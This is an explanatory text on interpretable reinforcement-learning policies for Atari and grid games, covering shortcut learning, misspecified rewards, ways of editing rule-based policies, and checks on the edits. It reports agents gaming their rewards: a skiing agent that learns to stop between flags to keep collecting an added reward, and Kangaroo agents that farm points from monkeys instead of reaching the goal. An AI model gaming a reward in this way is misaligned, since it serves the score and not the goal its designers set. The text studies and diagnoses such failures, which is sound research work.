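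Such a policy should worry a reader because no part of it takes the agent to the joey. Each test can still look reasonable on its own, since a kangaroo has good reason to consider its distance to a monkey. Checking which concepts each test uses will not reveal the omission, so the reader also has to write down the goal of the game and look for rules that move the agent toward it.

Delfosse and colleagues report in the HackAtari experiments that fighting monkeys earns 4.5 times as many points as pursuing the goal in the manual, which supports the view that the score is at fault. In the earlier SCoBots experiments, however, agents that received an extra reward for moving towards the joey completed the level and scored 4,050, more than the agents that stayed below. Staying below therefore did not earn the best available score. The climb is long and dangerous, and an agent that discovers the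 monkeys first may never get far enough to learn how many points the joey earns. It is unclear how much of the behaviour comes from the scoring and how much from the difficulty of the climb.

According to the Seaquest manual, the player should retrieve as many divers as possible. Kohler and colleagues point out that the game awards points for destroying enemies but none for collecting each diver. Their program brought at least one diver to the surface in only 18.6 percent of cases. The game does award points for rescuing a full group of six, according to an appendix to *HackAtari*. But a submarine that has to surface with fewer than six loses one of them, so small rescues earn no points and the agent gets little encouragement on the way to a large one.

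### When the rule is right and the person is wrong

A person's idea of good play can also be mistaken. A Pong policy can play well without ever looking at the opponent, though someone might think a good player has to know where the opponent is to aim past it. When Delfosse and colleagues retrained their agents with the opponent removed from the object list, the new agents won by 17.5 points on average, slightly more than the old ones. They used steep shots that the opponent has trouble reaching wherever it stands.

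The second step of the procedure can therefore only identify rules that may be bad. Removing every rule that a competent player finds strange would also remove good ideas that people have missed, such as the odd-looking fleets that the program EURISKO used to win a war-game tournament in 1981.

Researchers can tell the three cases apart by running both the agent's rule and the rule the person would prefer in the original game and in a variation that breaks the suspected correlation. They must measure progress toward the goal separately from the score, for instance by counting levels completed or divers rescued. The table shows the pattern to expect in each case.

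| Kind of conflict | Score in the original game | Goal in the original game | Variation that breaks the correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcut | About equal | About equal | The person's rule does better |
| Misspecified reward | The agent's rule does better | The person's rule does better | Depends on the change |
| Sound rule, mistaken person | The agent's rule does as well or better | The agent's rule does as well or better | The agent's rule still does as well or better |

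Pong fits the first row. When Kohler and colleagues replaced the opponent's height with the ball's, their program played the normal game equally well and kept its skill when the opponent froze. Kangaroo fits the second row less neatly, because the agents that reached the joey also scored more. Such a result suggests a fourth possibility, that the agent has not learned to play well. In Skiing, for example, unguided agents scored about −23,000 while random play scored about −17,000, so there is little point in looking for a clever reason behind their rules.

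Whether a rule counts as a shortcut also depends on what people want from the policy. Watching the opponent's paddle is an effective way to play Pong against the built-in opponent. It becomes a fault if the agent is supposed to cope with other opponents, or if people will rely on the agent to return the ball.

### Testing agents on easier games

The Pong result did not show how common such failures are. Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, tested a range of agents on 32 variations of 17 Atari games. By then, HackAtari contained 224 variations of 33 games.

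Most of the variations were meant to make the games easier. Earlier researchers had tested agents on harder versions, where a lower score is difficult to interpret. The agent may have learned the wrong skill, or the new game may simply be too hard for it, as it might be for a person. If the game becomes easier, an agent that has learned the intended skill should do at least as well as before, so a drop in score suggests that it relied on something else.

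To check that the games really were easier, Blüml and colleagues recruited people online. Each person practised one game for 10 to 15 minutes, played it for another 15 minutes, and then played a variation of it for 15 minutes. The study covered 15 games with one variation each. Participants received £7 and a bonus of up to £3 that depended on their scores. Of the 160 people who finished, the analysis kept 128 and excluded those who had stopped playing or had technical trouble. (The paper gives the figure as 134 in one place, but the description of the set-up and the appendix on the human study both give 128.)

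The neural networks had trained on the original games for 200 million frames and played the variations without any further training. Blüml and colleagues measured the effect of each variation as follows:

$$\text{change} = \frac{(M_{\text{var}} - R_{\text{var}}) - (M_{\text{orig}} - R_{\text{orig}})}{\lvert M_{\text{orig}} - R_{\text{orig}} \rvert}$$

M is the player's score and R is the score of random play, both measured in the same version of the game, either the variation or the original. A change of −100 percent means that the player scores no better than random play in the variation. In Pong, random play loses by 20.6 points whether or not the opponent is frozen. A network trained with PPO went from winning by 18 points to losing by 15 when the opponent was frozen, so its margin over random play fell from 38.6 points to 5.6, a change of −85 percent.

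The table shows scores for five of the games. IMPALA is another reinforcement-learning method, with a larger network than most of the others in the study.

| Game and variation | PPO | IMPALA | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong, opponent freezes after its shot | 18 → −15 | 9 → 6 | −15.2 → −12.2 |
| Freeway, all cars stopped | 31 → 8 | 33 → 35 | 17.7 → 35.8 |
| Kangaroo, no monkeys or coconuts | 13,525 → 0 | 6,244 → 0 | 460 → 2,431 |
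| Seaquest, no enemies | 1,836 → 0 | 951 → 0 | 2,626 → 12,192 |
| Ms. Pac-Man, different maze | 7,225 → 357 | 3,652 → 631 | 997 → 674 |

Freeway is perhaps the most striking case. The player guides a chicken across a road, and when all the cars are stopped, the player has little to do except walk it across. People doubled their score in this version, while the PPO network's score fell by three quarters.

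People improved strongly on 11 of the 15 games and noticeably on two more. They did slightly worse on Bank Heist and clearly worse on Ms. Pac-Man. IMPALA, the most robust of the pixel-based networks, still lost more than half of its margin over random play on 10 games.

The comparison favours people in several ways. They always played the original game first, so some of their improvement may come from practice. They could also keep learning during their 15 minutes with the variation, which the networks could not. The study presented the changes as unknown, but the sample information page for Freeway stated that all the cars would be stopped. Most people also started from a low level. In Pong they improved by 55 percent on the formula above and still lost by 12 points, only a little better than the PPO network and far worse than IMPALA.

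Not every variation was easier. The Bank Heist variation replaces two banks with police cars that chase the player. All the networks with published results for it scored zero, but people did no better than before, so difficulty could explain part of that drop. Blüml and colleagues acknowledge that the drops are hard to compare without a common scale of difficulty.

### Does a drop prove a shortcut?

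Blüml and colleagues conclude from the drops that the networks consistently rely on shortcuts. A check in the 2024 HackAtari experiments suggests that this conclusion is too broad. Delfosse and colleagues also trained new PPO networks directly on each variation, so these networks had no habits learned from the original game.

| Game and variation | Trained and tested on the original | Trained on the original, tested on the variation | Trained and tested on the variation |
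|---|---|---|---|
| Pong, opponent freezes after its shot | 16.0 | −12.6 | 18.1 |
| Ms. Pac-Man, different maze | 2,312 | 456 | 2,228 |
| Kangaroo, no monkeys or coconuts | 1,838 | 0 | 0 |
| Donkey Kong, no barrels | 3,480 | 0 | 0 |

In Pong, the new networks did very well. A network can therefore learn to play the frozen-opponent game from its score, so the old networks must have failed because of what they had learned before.

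In Kangaroo and Donkey Kong, the new networks also scored zero. They had never seen a monkey or a barrel, so a shortcut involving either cannot explain their failure. Removing the dangers also removed the points that the networks found easily, and the remaining points lay at the end of a long climb that they never completed by chance. People knew to climb, and in Donkey Kong they reached the experiment's cap of 50,000 points.

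Networks trained from the start on Seaquest without enemies also failed to learn. Players of this version score only by rescuing six divers, and people earned more than 12,000 points, over four times their score in the normal game. The score therefore does reward the goal in the manual, and rather generously. Agents leave the divers behind at least partly because a reward that arrives only after six rescues is hard to discover, so the earlier diagnosis of a misspecified reward is only part of the explanation.

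An agent's score can also drop because the picture is unfamiliar. In Boxing, changing the player's colour to red took the PPO network from 99 points to −1. A network trained on masks that mark where the objects are, without their colours, scored 96 both before and after the change. The PPO network may have learned how to box but failed to identify which boxer it controlled. Its reliance on a colour that is irrelevant to boxing could be called a shortcut, but it is a failure to recognise an object rather than a bad reason for choosing an action.

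This is why the frozen opponent in Pong is better evidence than the invisible one, at least for networks that work from pixels. A screen with no opponent looks unlike anything in training. With a frozen opponent, every object has its usual shape and colour, and only the relation between the paddle and the ball has changed.

Ms. Pac-Man is an intermediate case. The new networks learned the second maze without trouble, so the old ones had learned something specific to the first, probably a route. But the people in the 2025 study also did worse in the new maze, possibly because they were tired or had settled on a safe path. Memorising a route is the same kind of weakness as relying on the coordinate rules that failed on new grid sizes in DoorKey. It does not involve a misleading cue like the opponent's paddle.

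A drop in performance is therefore good evidence of a shortcut if the variation is still learnable, the agent can still reach points through the intended behaviour, and the objects look the same. The Pong test meets all three conditions. If the policy is readable, a reader can also look for direct evidence by checking whether the rules mention what the variation changed.

The reverse inference is even weaker, because each variation tests only the correlation it breaks. IMPALA performed almost as well against the frozen Pong opponent, which suggests that it did not follow the opponent's paddle much, but it could still have relied on other correlations.

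### Readable agents take shortcuts too

Blüml and colleagues also tested agents that work from objects, including SCoBots agents with decision trees. Their overall score, measured against expert human players, fell by 20 percent, the smallest drop of any agent in the study. On 9 of the 15 games in the human comparison, they lost less than 30 percent of their margin over random play.

Much of this advantage probably comes from the object list, not the tree. If the list gives the player's position but not its colour, repainting the player does not change the policy's input. Neural networks that took objects as input also performed well under most colour changes. But when the game's behaviour changed, the scores of all the object-based agents dropped sharply on most games. The percentages need careful reading because they compare each agent with its own earlier score, and a score that was low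 to begin with has less room to fall.

A tree cannot be expected to avoid shortcuts, because training favours whatever raises the score and distillation favours whatever reproduces the teacher's actions. In normal Pong, the two paddles and the ball give almost the same information, so neither process strongly favours the ball. A person has to supply that preference, and they can't object to what the policy uses until they know what it is.

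Readable rules helped expose a fault that the pixel-based networks shared with the tree. It had gone unnoticed in the networks because they scored well and their importance maps looked plausible. Delfosse and colleagues thought of hiding the opponent because they had seen its paddle named in the tree.

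## Changing the rules

Someone who finds a bad rule can rewrite it or change the training that produced it. Rewriting takes seconds and leaves the rest of the policy unchanged, but it only works if the fault is confined to a few lines. The edits below range from changing one word to running a new round of training.

### Replacing one concept in a test

In the Pong program that Kohler and colleagues distilled, the opponent's height appears in a single test. With the objects renamed to match the earlier examples, that part of the program looks like this:

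```python
if ball.x <= 0.05:             # ball roughly in the opponent's half
    if opponent.y <= 0.25:
        return "LEFT"          # moves the paddle down
    else:
        return "RIGHT"         # moves the paddle up
```

They changed one name and nothing else:

```python
    if ball.y <= 0.25:         # was: opponent.y <= 0.25
```

The edited program played the normal game as well as before and coped with the frozen opponent, without a new network or a new tree.

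The threshold of 0.25 was chosen for the opponent's height, but it also works for the ball's height because the two are nearly the same in normal play. The old and new tests disagree only when the threshold lies between the two heights. If the heights typically differ by about 4 pixels on a court of 156, as estimated earlier, the tests disagree in roughly 2 percent of states. Against a frozen opponent, the two heights can be far apart, so the tests disagree much more often.

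The edited rule still looks odd. While the ball is far away, the paddle moves down if the ball is high and up if it is low. Swapping the two actions as well would make the rule look more natural, but it would reverse the agent's move in every state that reaches the test, instead of in about 2 percent of them, and the program already plays well.

Replacing a concept is a good choice when the wrong concept appears in few tests and the right and wrong concepts have similar values in normal play.

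### Adding a rule at the top

In Seaquest, the program had no rule for taking collected divers to the surface, so there was no test to correct. Kohler and colleagues added two lines at the start of a 32-node program:

```python
if diver_0.x > 0:
    return "UP"
```

The share of cases in which the submarine saved at least one diver rose from 18.6 to 98.5 percent.

The condition tests a diver's horizontal position, which seems a strange reason to surface. Presumably the position stays at zero until the submarine picks up a diver, so the condition tests whether one is on board. Anyone reading the program later would have to know this convention.

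Kohler and colleagues judged this edit by the number of rescues rather than the game score, which may well have fallen. The game awards points for rescuing a group of six divers, but the edited program heads for the surface as soon as it has one diver. It also stops shooting on the way up, because it returns `UP` instead of the `UPFIRE` action used elsewhere in the program. Waiting for six divers would fit the scoring better, but the submarine would have to survive much longer before the rule applied.

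An overriding rule suits situations where one action is clearly right and a short condition can identify when to take it. Bastani and colleagues added such a test to their Pong tree.

### Why the order of rules matters

In an ordered list like the Pong clauses, a rule at the top takes precedence over everything below it. *Teleo-Reactive Programs for Agent Control* (Nilsson, 1994) describes agents that constantly recheck such a list and switch actions as soon as a different rule becomes the first whose condition is true.

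*Visualizing Rule Sets* (2021) calls a rule in such a list active only if the conditions before it are false. If rule k has the condition c_k, the agent therefore follows it only when

$$c_k \land \lnot c_1 \land \lnot c_2 \land \cdots \land \lnot c_{k-1}$$

is true, where ∧ means "and" and ¬ means "not". Adding a condition at the top narrows every rule below it, even though their text stays the same.

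Take this made-up list for Seaquest:

```
1.  up       :- low(oxygen).
2.  fire     :- ahead(enemy).
3.  approach :- visible(diver).
4.  patrol.
```

Suppose someone adds the rule `up :- aboard(diver)`. The table shows what the submarine does when it has plenty of oxygen, depending on where the new rule goes.

| Situation | Original list | New rule first | New rule after rule 2 | New rule after rule 3 |
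|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enemy ahead, no diver aboard | fire | fire | fire | fire |
| Enemy ahead, one diver aboard | fire | up | fire | fire |
| Another diver in view, one aboard | approach | up | up | approach |
| Nothing in view, one diver aboard | patrol | up | up | up |

If the new rule is placed first, it disables rules 2, 3 and 4 whenever a diver is aboard, so the submarine neither defends itself nor collects more divers. If it is placed after rule 3, it replaces only patrolling.

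A broad condition at the top can even trap the agent. Suppose the submarine picks up a second diver on its way to the surface. Surfacing with fewer than six divers removes only one, so the condition is still true and the submarine stays at the surface. Kohler and colleagues' edited program could have the same problem.

General rules usually go near the end as defaults, after the more specific ones, as *Induction of First-Order Decision Lists* recommends for ordered logical clauses. A new rule should go above the default it corrects but below any rule for a more urgent situation.

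*Continuation-Guided LLM Evolution of Program Policies and Goal Compilers in Craftax* (Gallego, 2026) uses this arrangement in a much larger policy. Craftax is a survival game in which the agent gathers materials, makes tools and descends through increasingly dangerous floors. The policy has 149 ordered rules, with survival and combat at the top. To give the agent a new task, a program writes one new rule and inserts it below the survival rules. It also disables the old rule for descending to the last floor, which could otherwise pull the agent away from the new task.

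One task was to visit the first floor underground, return to the surface, collect six pieces of coal and go down to the second floor with at least two left. On 48 tasks not used during development, agents with an inserted rule succeeded 71.3 percent of the time, compared with 36.2 percent for agents that kept the old strategy and only obeyed the limits on using materials.

### Editing rules that have no order

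Some policies consist of independent rules, so a new rule cannot override the others by being placed first. In *Neural DNF-MT*, Baugh, Dickens and Russo (2025) trained networks that can be converted into such rules, requiring exactly one action to be true in each state.

Their agent had to walk down a corridor with three doors, opening each with an action called toggle. They then changed the ending so that the agent had to stop in front of the goal and toggle it instead of walking onto it. An ordinary network trained on the original corridor failed to finish. After a person edited the rules, the agent finished in the fewest possible steps. Two of the four edited rules were:

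```
action(forward) :- not a_1, a_2.
action(toggle)  :- a_1, not a_3, a_12.
```

When `a_1` is true, only the toggle rule can apply, and when it is false, only the forward rule can. In an ordered list, the editor would only have had to put the toggle rule first, but here they have to write the exception into both rules. They also have to work out what `a_1` means, because the network created that feature during training.

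Baugh and colleagues then turned the edited rules back into a network without any training. True counts as 1 and false as −1. Each condition gets a weight of 6 if it must be true and −6 if it must be false. For a rule with n conditions, the network computes

$$z = \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i x_i - 6(n-1)$$

where x_i is the value of condition i and w_i is its weight. The rule applies if z is positive. The toggle rule has three conditions, so the network subtracts 12. If all three are met, z is 18 − 12 = 6. If one fails, z is 6 − 12 = −6. The network therefore follows the edited rule exactly, and it runs much faster than the logic program.

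This kind of edit is possible only if training produces rules that convert cleanly into a program. Of 32 training runs, 25 produced usable programs. Six of the others never solved the corridor, and one produced rules that could choose two actions at once.

### Splitting the game between two policies

A single small program could not match the network at Tennis, where the player needs a different strategy on each side of the net. Kohler and colleagues divided the game by the player's position, distilled a 32-node program for each part and joined them with one test:

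```python
if player.y - opponent.y > 0:
    return lower_side_policy(state)
else:
    return upper_side_policy(state)
```

The combined policy scored higher than a single program of 32 or 64 nodes. Since it is about as large as the 64-node program, its advantage must come from the split and not from extra rules.

The fitting routine, CART, could have chosen this test, but it picks tests for their immediate benefit. Suppose the player should run left on one side of the net and right on the other when the situation is otherwise the same. If half the records on each side are LEFT and half are RIGHT, dividing them by side leaves the same mixture in both groups. The Gini index stays at 0.5, so the division has no immediate benefit. But one more test might then sort the actions perfectly, and a person who knows the game can make the division anyway.

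This edit requires a new round of distillation, which takes minutes, but the original network can still serve as the teacher. The edit suits games with clearly separate phases or areas. If the agent often crosses the boundary, the switch between programs needs particular attention, because each program learned from only one part of the game.

### When a local edit cannot work

The Pong repair was easy because the opponent's height appeared in only one test, by itself. Kohler and colleagues also printed the rules of a SCoBots agent for Pong, and those rules refer to the opponent in many places. Some test its previous height, others test its distance from the ball, and others test where one object would meet another's path.

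Replacing every "opponent" with "ball" would break these rules. The distance between the opponent and the ball would become the distance between the ball and itself, which is always zero, so a test of that distance would give the same answer in every state. An editor would have to decide for each rule what to use instead, then choose new thresholds.

Changing a test near the top of a tree can also send the agent to leaves whose actions don't suit its current state, because CART chose each leaf's action from the records that originally reached it. The Pong edit largely avoided this problem because it redirected few states in normal play.

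With other policies, an editor has no clear place to start. In DiPRL's programs, every test combines all the features, so removing one feature changes every test, and nothing indicates how to adjust the other weights. The DoorKey trees that used coordinates had more than 350 leaves tied to positions on one grid, so no small edit would turn them into rules about keys and doors.

A short program can also rest on the wrong idea. *Think Offline, Act in Real Time* (Qiu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) studied a language model that revises game-playing programs based on how they play. In Snake, a crash could come from misjudging the head's position, a bad turning rule or turning too late. The model may keep improving its estimate of how the snake moves in pixels when it should be tracking the snake on a grid. With a larger budget, the best of four independent attempts reached 65.2 percent average progress,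 compared with 59.8 percent for four that reviewed each other's work. Starting again can therefore be a better use of effort than making more repairs.

It also helps to know in advance what a change could affect. *TactiNavi* (2026) describes a language-model coach for game players that records which rules depend on which conditions, so its developers can see what a revision might affect.

### Retraining without a concept

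If a bad concept appears throughout a policy, removing it before training is more reliable than editing every rule. Delfosse and colleagues took the opponent out of the object list for Pong, trained a new network for 20 million frames and distilled it into a new tree. The new agents scored about as well as the old ones and could also play when the opponent was invisible.

Training took about five hours and 40 minutes, two hours less than with the full list. Delfosse and colleagues had also removed colours and several relations, so not all of the reduction came from removing the opponent. Training was still far more work than changing one name in a program.

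Removing the opponent's position guarantees that no branch can use it, whereas after an edit to one test, other tests may still do so. But removal also prevents good uses of the concept, such as aiming away from the opponent. It also blocks only the concept that someone has identified. If another object happened to follow the ball, the new agent could learn to rely on that object instead.

### Adding a reward in the agent's own concepts

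Removing a concept cannot teach the agent something it has never learned to do. The Kangaroo agents had no rules for climbing to the joey, and an overriding rule would have had to contain the whole route. Delfosse and colleagues instead gave the agents an extra reward, built from the same concepts that their rules use:

$$R^{\text{exp}} = \sum_g \alpha_g\, g$$

Here g is the value of a concept, such as a distance or a speed, and α_g is a number that a person chooses. A positive α_g rewards higher values and a negative one penalises them. The agent receives this reward at each step in addition to the game's own. For example, if α_g is −0.1 for the vertical distance between the paddle and the ball in Pong, the added reward is −2 at each step when they are 20 pixels apart.

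Delfosse and colleagues also tried to repair Pong by rewarding the agent for staying near the ball. An untrained agent then hit a winning shot about every 820 steps instead of about every 2,230, so it had more successes to learn from. They report that the trained agents did not rely on the opponent. This is a weaker safeguard than removing the opponent, because information about the opponent was still available to the agents.

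For Kangaroo, the reward follows the zigzag route to the top. Slightly simplified, it is:

```python
if floor % 2 == 0:            # 0 is the top floor, 3 the bottom
    bonus = -player.dx        # reward moving left
else:
    bonus = player.dx         # reward moving right
bonus -= player.dy / 5        # reward moving up
```

`dx` and `dy` are the changes in the player's position; `dx` is positive to the right and `dy` is positive downwards. On the bottom floor, moving 4 pixels right earns 4 points and moving back loses them, so moving back and forth earns nothing. Climbing 5 pixels earns 1 point.

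The retrained agents completed the level and scored higher than before, although their shorter list of concepts and actions may also have helped. Delfosse and colleagues describe the reward as progress towards the joey, but the code never uses the joey's position. A person wrote the route into the reward, so it could lead the agent the wrong way on a level with a different layout.

Skiing shows how easily an added reward can go wrong. The game penalises the agent for time at every step but for missed flags only at the end, so the agent struggles to connect its steering with the result. Delfosse and colleagues first added a reward based on the horizontal distance to the next two flags. The agent learned to stop between the flags, where it could keep collecting the reward.

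They corrected this by rewarding speed as well. Their main formula also replaces the distance to the flags with the change in that distance:

$$R^{\text{exp}}_t = \sum_{f} \bigl(D_{t-1}(f) - D_t(f)\bigr) + v_t$$

D_t(f) is the distance to flag f at step t, and v_t is the downhill speed. The published formula subtracts the distances in the opposite order, which would reward moving away from the flags if D is an ordinary distance. For one pair of flags, the progress terms add up to the starting distance minus the final distance. An agent that stands still receives no reward from either part.

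The average score improved from about −23,000 to −6,530. This is still below the human reference score of −4,336, although Delfosse and colleagues describe it as human-level. The agents closed about 83 percent of the gap between random play and the human score, with large differences between runs.

Adding a reward is the best option when the policy lacks a skill and a person can describe progress towards it. But the new reward may also be misspecified, as the stationary skier shows, so someone has to watch how the retrained agent behaves.

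### Asking for a change in ordinary language

When a policy is a program, a person can describe a change and let a language model write it. In Gallego's Craftax experiments, people typed short requests to coding agents, which then edited the policy and ran it. One person asked for goals more strategic than reaching the next floor, with diamond armour as an example.

A new goal that followed that request literally raised the agent's average armour on entering one floor from 4.30 to 4.54, but it had almost no effect on how often the agent reached the last floor. The new armour sometimes replaced a piece the agent already had, or used up diamonds that could have made a better pickaxe. Goals that fitted into trips the agent was already making worked better and raised the share of games in which it reached the last floor from 30.9 to 34.1 percent.

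In another case, the coding agents added a planner to keep the player supplied with water. The planner halved the time the player spent without water but lowered the share of games that reached the last floor by 2.3 percentage points, because its routes passed water guarded by enemies. Even when a request is clear and the code fulfills it, the edit can make the whole policy worse. Over two rounds of development, the coding agents tried 152 edits and kept nine.

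Models can also revise programs without a specific request from a person. In *Learning Game-Playing Agents with Generative Code Optimization* (2025), a language model improves programs that play Atari games, using records of play and written feedback. These programs were competitive with networks trained by reinforcement learning and took 52 to 98 percent less training time.

Qiu and colleagues compared revising a program with training a network that plays from the screen. On 170 game tasks, the programs averaged 47.8 percent progress and the network 30.9 percent. Further training on a single game improved the network only modestly. The comparison favours the programs, because a much larger model wrote them and each of their results was the best of up to eight attempts. It still suggests that editing code can be an efficient way to adapt to a new game.

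*IF:CARGO* (2026) uses a more restricted approach. Players of this puzzle game control robots by writing if-then rules in ordinary language. A language model translates each sentence into a fixed form with a condition, an action and a target. The game then checks that the rule is possible and carries it out the same way every time. The model may misunderstand the sentence, but it has no influence after translating it.

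A rulebook lacks this separation, because the model interprets the text again on every turn. In the system of Wang and colleagues, new strategy advice can affect the next game without changing the model's weights. A person could correct an entry just as quickly, for instance by deleting the claim that holes in Frozen Lake are walls. But the entries have no fixed order of precedence, so if two conflict, which one the model follows depends on how it interprets them. Wang and colleagues had the model make all the revisions itself, so their experiments do not show how reliably it would follow a person's corrections.

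## Checking an edited policy before using it

An edit can do what its author intended and still make the policy worse, as the water planner in Craftax did. The simplest check is to run the old and new policies on the same games and compare the results. In a small game whose rules are fully known, a computer can also calculate the effect of an edit exactly. For some policies, it can prove that a particular mistake never happens.

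### Replaying the same games

A game program generates its random events from a starting number called a seed. If both policies play with the same seed, they start from the same position and meet the same random events, at least until their actions differ. The tester subtracts the old policy's return from the new one's in each game and averages the differences. The typical error of that average is

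$$\text{error} = \sqrt{\frac{\sigma_{\text{old}}^2 + \sigma_{\text{new}}^2 - 2\rho\,\sigma_{\text{old}}\,\sigma_{\text{new}}}{n}}$$

Here each σ is the standard deviation of one policy's returns, n is the number of seeds, and ρ is the correlation between the two policies' returns on the same seed. Suppose both standard deviations are 100 and each policy plays 100 games. If the returns are unrelated, the typical error is about 14 points, too large to reliably detect an improvement of 10. If difficult starts lower both policies' returns and ρ is 0.9, the error falls to about 4.5, small enough to detect the same improvement. Garrido-Merchán compared policies for the control tasks this way, with 300 games each on a shared list of seeds.

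The method works less well if the seed does not fully determine the game. According to *Imitation-Projected Programmatic Reinforcement Learning* (2019), the racing simulator TORCS can behave differently even with the same seed. Verma and colleagues treated lap times within one second of each other as equal, because different starting positions could explain such a gap. Running the old policy twice on every seed directly measures the remaining noise.

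When several edits have been tried, the final comparison of the best one should use new seeds, as with pruned trees. Kohler and colleagues ran each of their selected programs for another 100 games.

To see what an edit changed, the tester collects states from both policies' games and lists those where the two policies choose different actions. Average returns don't show these differences. The states have to come from both sets of games because each policy may reach situations that the other avoids. The table shows three made-up entries for the simple Pong policy, where the old version follows the opponent's paddle and the new one follows the ball.

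| Game | ball.y | opponent.y | player.y | Old action | New action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 100 | 104 | 93 | DOWN | STAY |
| Normal | 97 | 101 | 97 | STAY | UP |
| Frozen opponent | 60 | 115 | 106 | STAY | UP |

In the two normal states, the paddle is close to the ball and either action works. In the third, the old policy is about to lose the point. The two policies would therefore earn similar returns in the normal game, and their differences matter only in the variation. The list can also reveal mistakes in the edit. For example, if a new rule about divers changes an action when no diver is aboard, its condition is probably wrong.

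The tester should rerun the variation that exposed the original fault, along with some others, because a repair can make the policy depend on something new. A readable policy makes it easier to choose the other variations. Verma and colleagues knew that their racing programs relied on the sensors for engine speed and track position, so they made those sensors fail at random. With a failure probability of 50 percent, the program drove 1,976 metres on the easier track before crashing, while the network drove 21.

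Even when a policy does well in a variation, the reason may be uninteresting. *Common Benchmarks Undervalue the Generalization Power of Programmatic Policies* revisits the finding that Verma and colleagues' programs could finish unfamiliar tracks on which the networks crashed. It proposes that the programs did better because they drove more slowly, which makes sharp turns easier, rather than because they were programs. An edit that happened to lower a car's target speed could likewise be mistaken for a better steering rule.

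Replay is also poor at finding rare failures. In *VESPA*, König, Marton and colleagues (2026) examined a decision tree that balanced the pole in CartPole with a nearly perfect average return. When they tried 100 million starting states, the tree failed within 200 steps from 12 of them. A test of 1,000 games would have had about a 1 in 8,000 chance of including such a state. After n games without a failure, a tester can be 95 percent confident only that the failure rate is below about 3/n, so ruling out a rate as low as this tree's would take about 25 million games.

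### What a disagreement can cost

The list of disagreements gives their number, and a standard bound turns that number into a limit on the lost return. Garrido-Merchán proved a version of it for a network and the rules distilled from it. It applies equally to an old and a new policy, provided that each always takes the same action in the same state:

$$J(\text{old}) - J(\text{new}) \le \frac{2\,R_{\max}\,\varepsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

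J is the expected return, R_max is the largest reward or penalty possible in one step, and γ is the discount factor. The disagreement rate ε is the share of the old policy's steps where the new policy would act differently, with later steps counting for less.

With R_max = 1, γ = 0.99 and a disagreement rate of 1 percent, the bound is 2 × 0.01 / 0.0001 = 200. Returns can only range from −100 to 100, so no two policies can differ by more than 200 and the bound gives no information. For the bound to guarantee a loss of at most 1 point, the policies could disagree in no more than one state out of 20,000.

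The bound is so large because it allows for the worst case at every disagreement. With γ at 0.99, a game has a weighted length of 100 steps, so a disagreement rate of 1 percent amounts to one disagreement per game. In the worst case, that single action turns the best possible future into the worst possible one, a loss of 200.

The performance-difference identity replaces this assumption with the actual cost. Sham Kakade and John Langford published it in 2002, and for two policies of this kind it comes to

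$$J(\text{old}) - J(\text{new}) = \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\sum_{s \in D} d(s)\,A(s)$$

D is the set of states where the policies disagree, and d(s) is the share of the old policy's playing time spent in state s, weighted as before. A(s) is the advantage of the old action, which is the return from taking the old policy's action once and then following the new policy, minus the return from following the new policy from the start. States where the policies agree contribute nothing because the two returns are the same.

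Suppose again that the policies disagree 1 percent of the time, and that the old action is better by 0.05 on average in those states. The loss is exactly 100 × 0.01 × 0.05 = 0.05, compared with the earlier limit of 200. This includes the later effects of each changed action, because the advantage is measured over the whole remaining game.

Advantages can also be negative, when the new action is better. If the old action is worse by 0.1 in three quarters of the disagreements and better by 0.1 in the rest, the average advantage is −0.05 and the edit gains 0.05. Garrido-Merchán also uses a more cautious version, the advantage-gap certificate, which adds up the absolute values of the advantages. In this example, it would guarantee that the returns differ by at most 0.1.

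Computing the advantages is the hard part because it requires the new policy's expected return from every state on the list. If a game can save and restore its state, a tester can estimate an advantage by playing on from the same point many times with each action. The estimate has some error, so the guarantee no longer holds.

### An editing loop that calculates the return

KeyDoor, the grid game with a key and a locked door, is small enough that a policy's value can be calculated exactly instead of estimated. Garrido-Merchán's program lists all 16,944 states the agent can reach and writes one equation for each. An action taken in a given state always has the same result in this game, so the value of a state is the reward for the policy's next action plus 0.99 times the value of the next state.

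Reaching the goal earns 1 point, and each step subtracts 0.01. If the policy goes straight to the goal, a state one step away has a value of 0.99, and a state two steps away has a value of −0.01 + 0.99 × 0.99 = 0.9701. Solving all the equations together gives the exact average return over every possible starting layout, which is 0.8122 for the best possible policy.

From these values, the program can calculate the worst-case bound, the certificate and the true difference in return. The table compares the three for rules distilled from fifteen fully trained networks and fifteen whose training stopped early. The rules are measured against the network's top-ranked action in each state, and the averages leave out the best and worst quarters of the runs.

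| Rules | Worst-case bound | Certificate | True difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| From fully trained networks | 994 | 0.073 | 0.073 |
| From networks stopped early, before editing | 5,780 | 0.739 | 0.366 |
| From networks stopped early, after editing | 6,240 | 0.573 | 0.573 |

For the fully trained networks, the certificate was tighter than the worst-case bound by a median factor of about 13,700. It matched the true difference because the network's action was never better than the rules' action where the two disagreed. All the advantages therefore had the same sign, and ignoring the signs did not change the size of the total. The rules played better than the network, so the difference was a gain. In the second row, some disagreements helped and others hurt, so the certificate was about twice the true difference.

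The same exact calculation drives an editing loop:

1. The program proposes an edit, which can add a more specific clause, change the order of the clauses or delete one. It cannot delete the default clause at the end.
2. It calculates the exact return of the edited list.
3. It keeps the edit if the return rises by at least a fixed margin, and discards it otherwise.
4. It stops when no proposed edit meets the margin.

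Ringer and Tokic's pruning method accepts small losses in exchange for a shorter tree, but this loop accepts none. The loop must also end, because each accepted edit raises the return by at least the margin and the return cannot exceed 0.8122. If a list starts with a return of 0.50 and the margin is 0.01, at most 31 edits can succeed. The final list may not be the best possible one, because the loop can miss an improvement that needs two changes at once.

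The rules from fully trained networks already had the best possible return, so the loop accepted no edits to them. The striking factor of 13,700 therefore comes from rules that the loop never changed. Editing mattered for the other fifteen lists, whose average return was 0.603 at first. The loop improved ten of them and left five unchanged, with at most two accepted edits per list. Fourteen then had the best possible return, and the last had 0.8108. (The paper's abstract gives all fifteen as optimal, but its results section gives fourteen.)

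All fifteen edited lists also beat the networks they came from, by about 0.10 on average, when the networks sampled actions from their learned probabilities. Yet the lists agreed with the networks in only about 71 percent of the states the networks visited. A fidelity check would have counted many of these improvements as errors.

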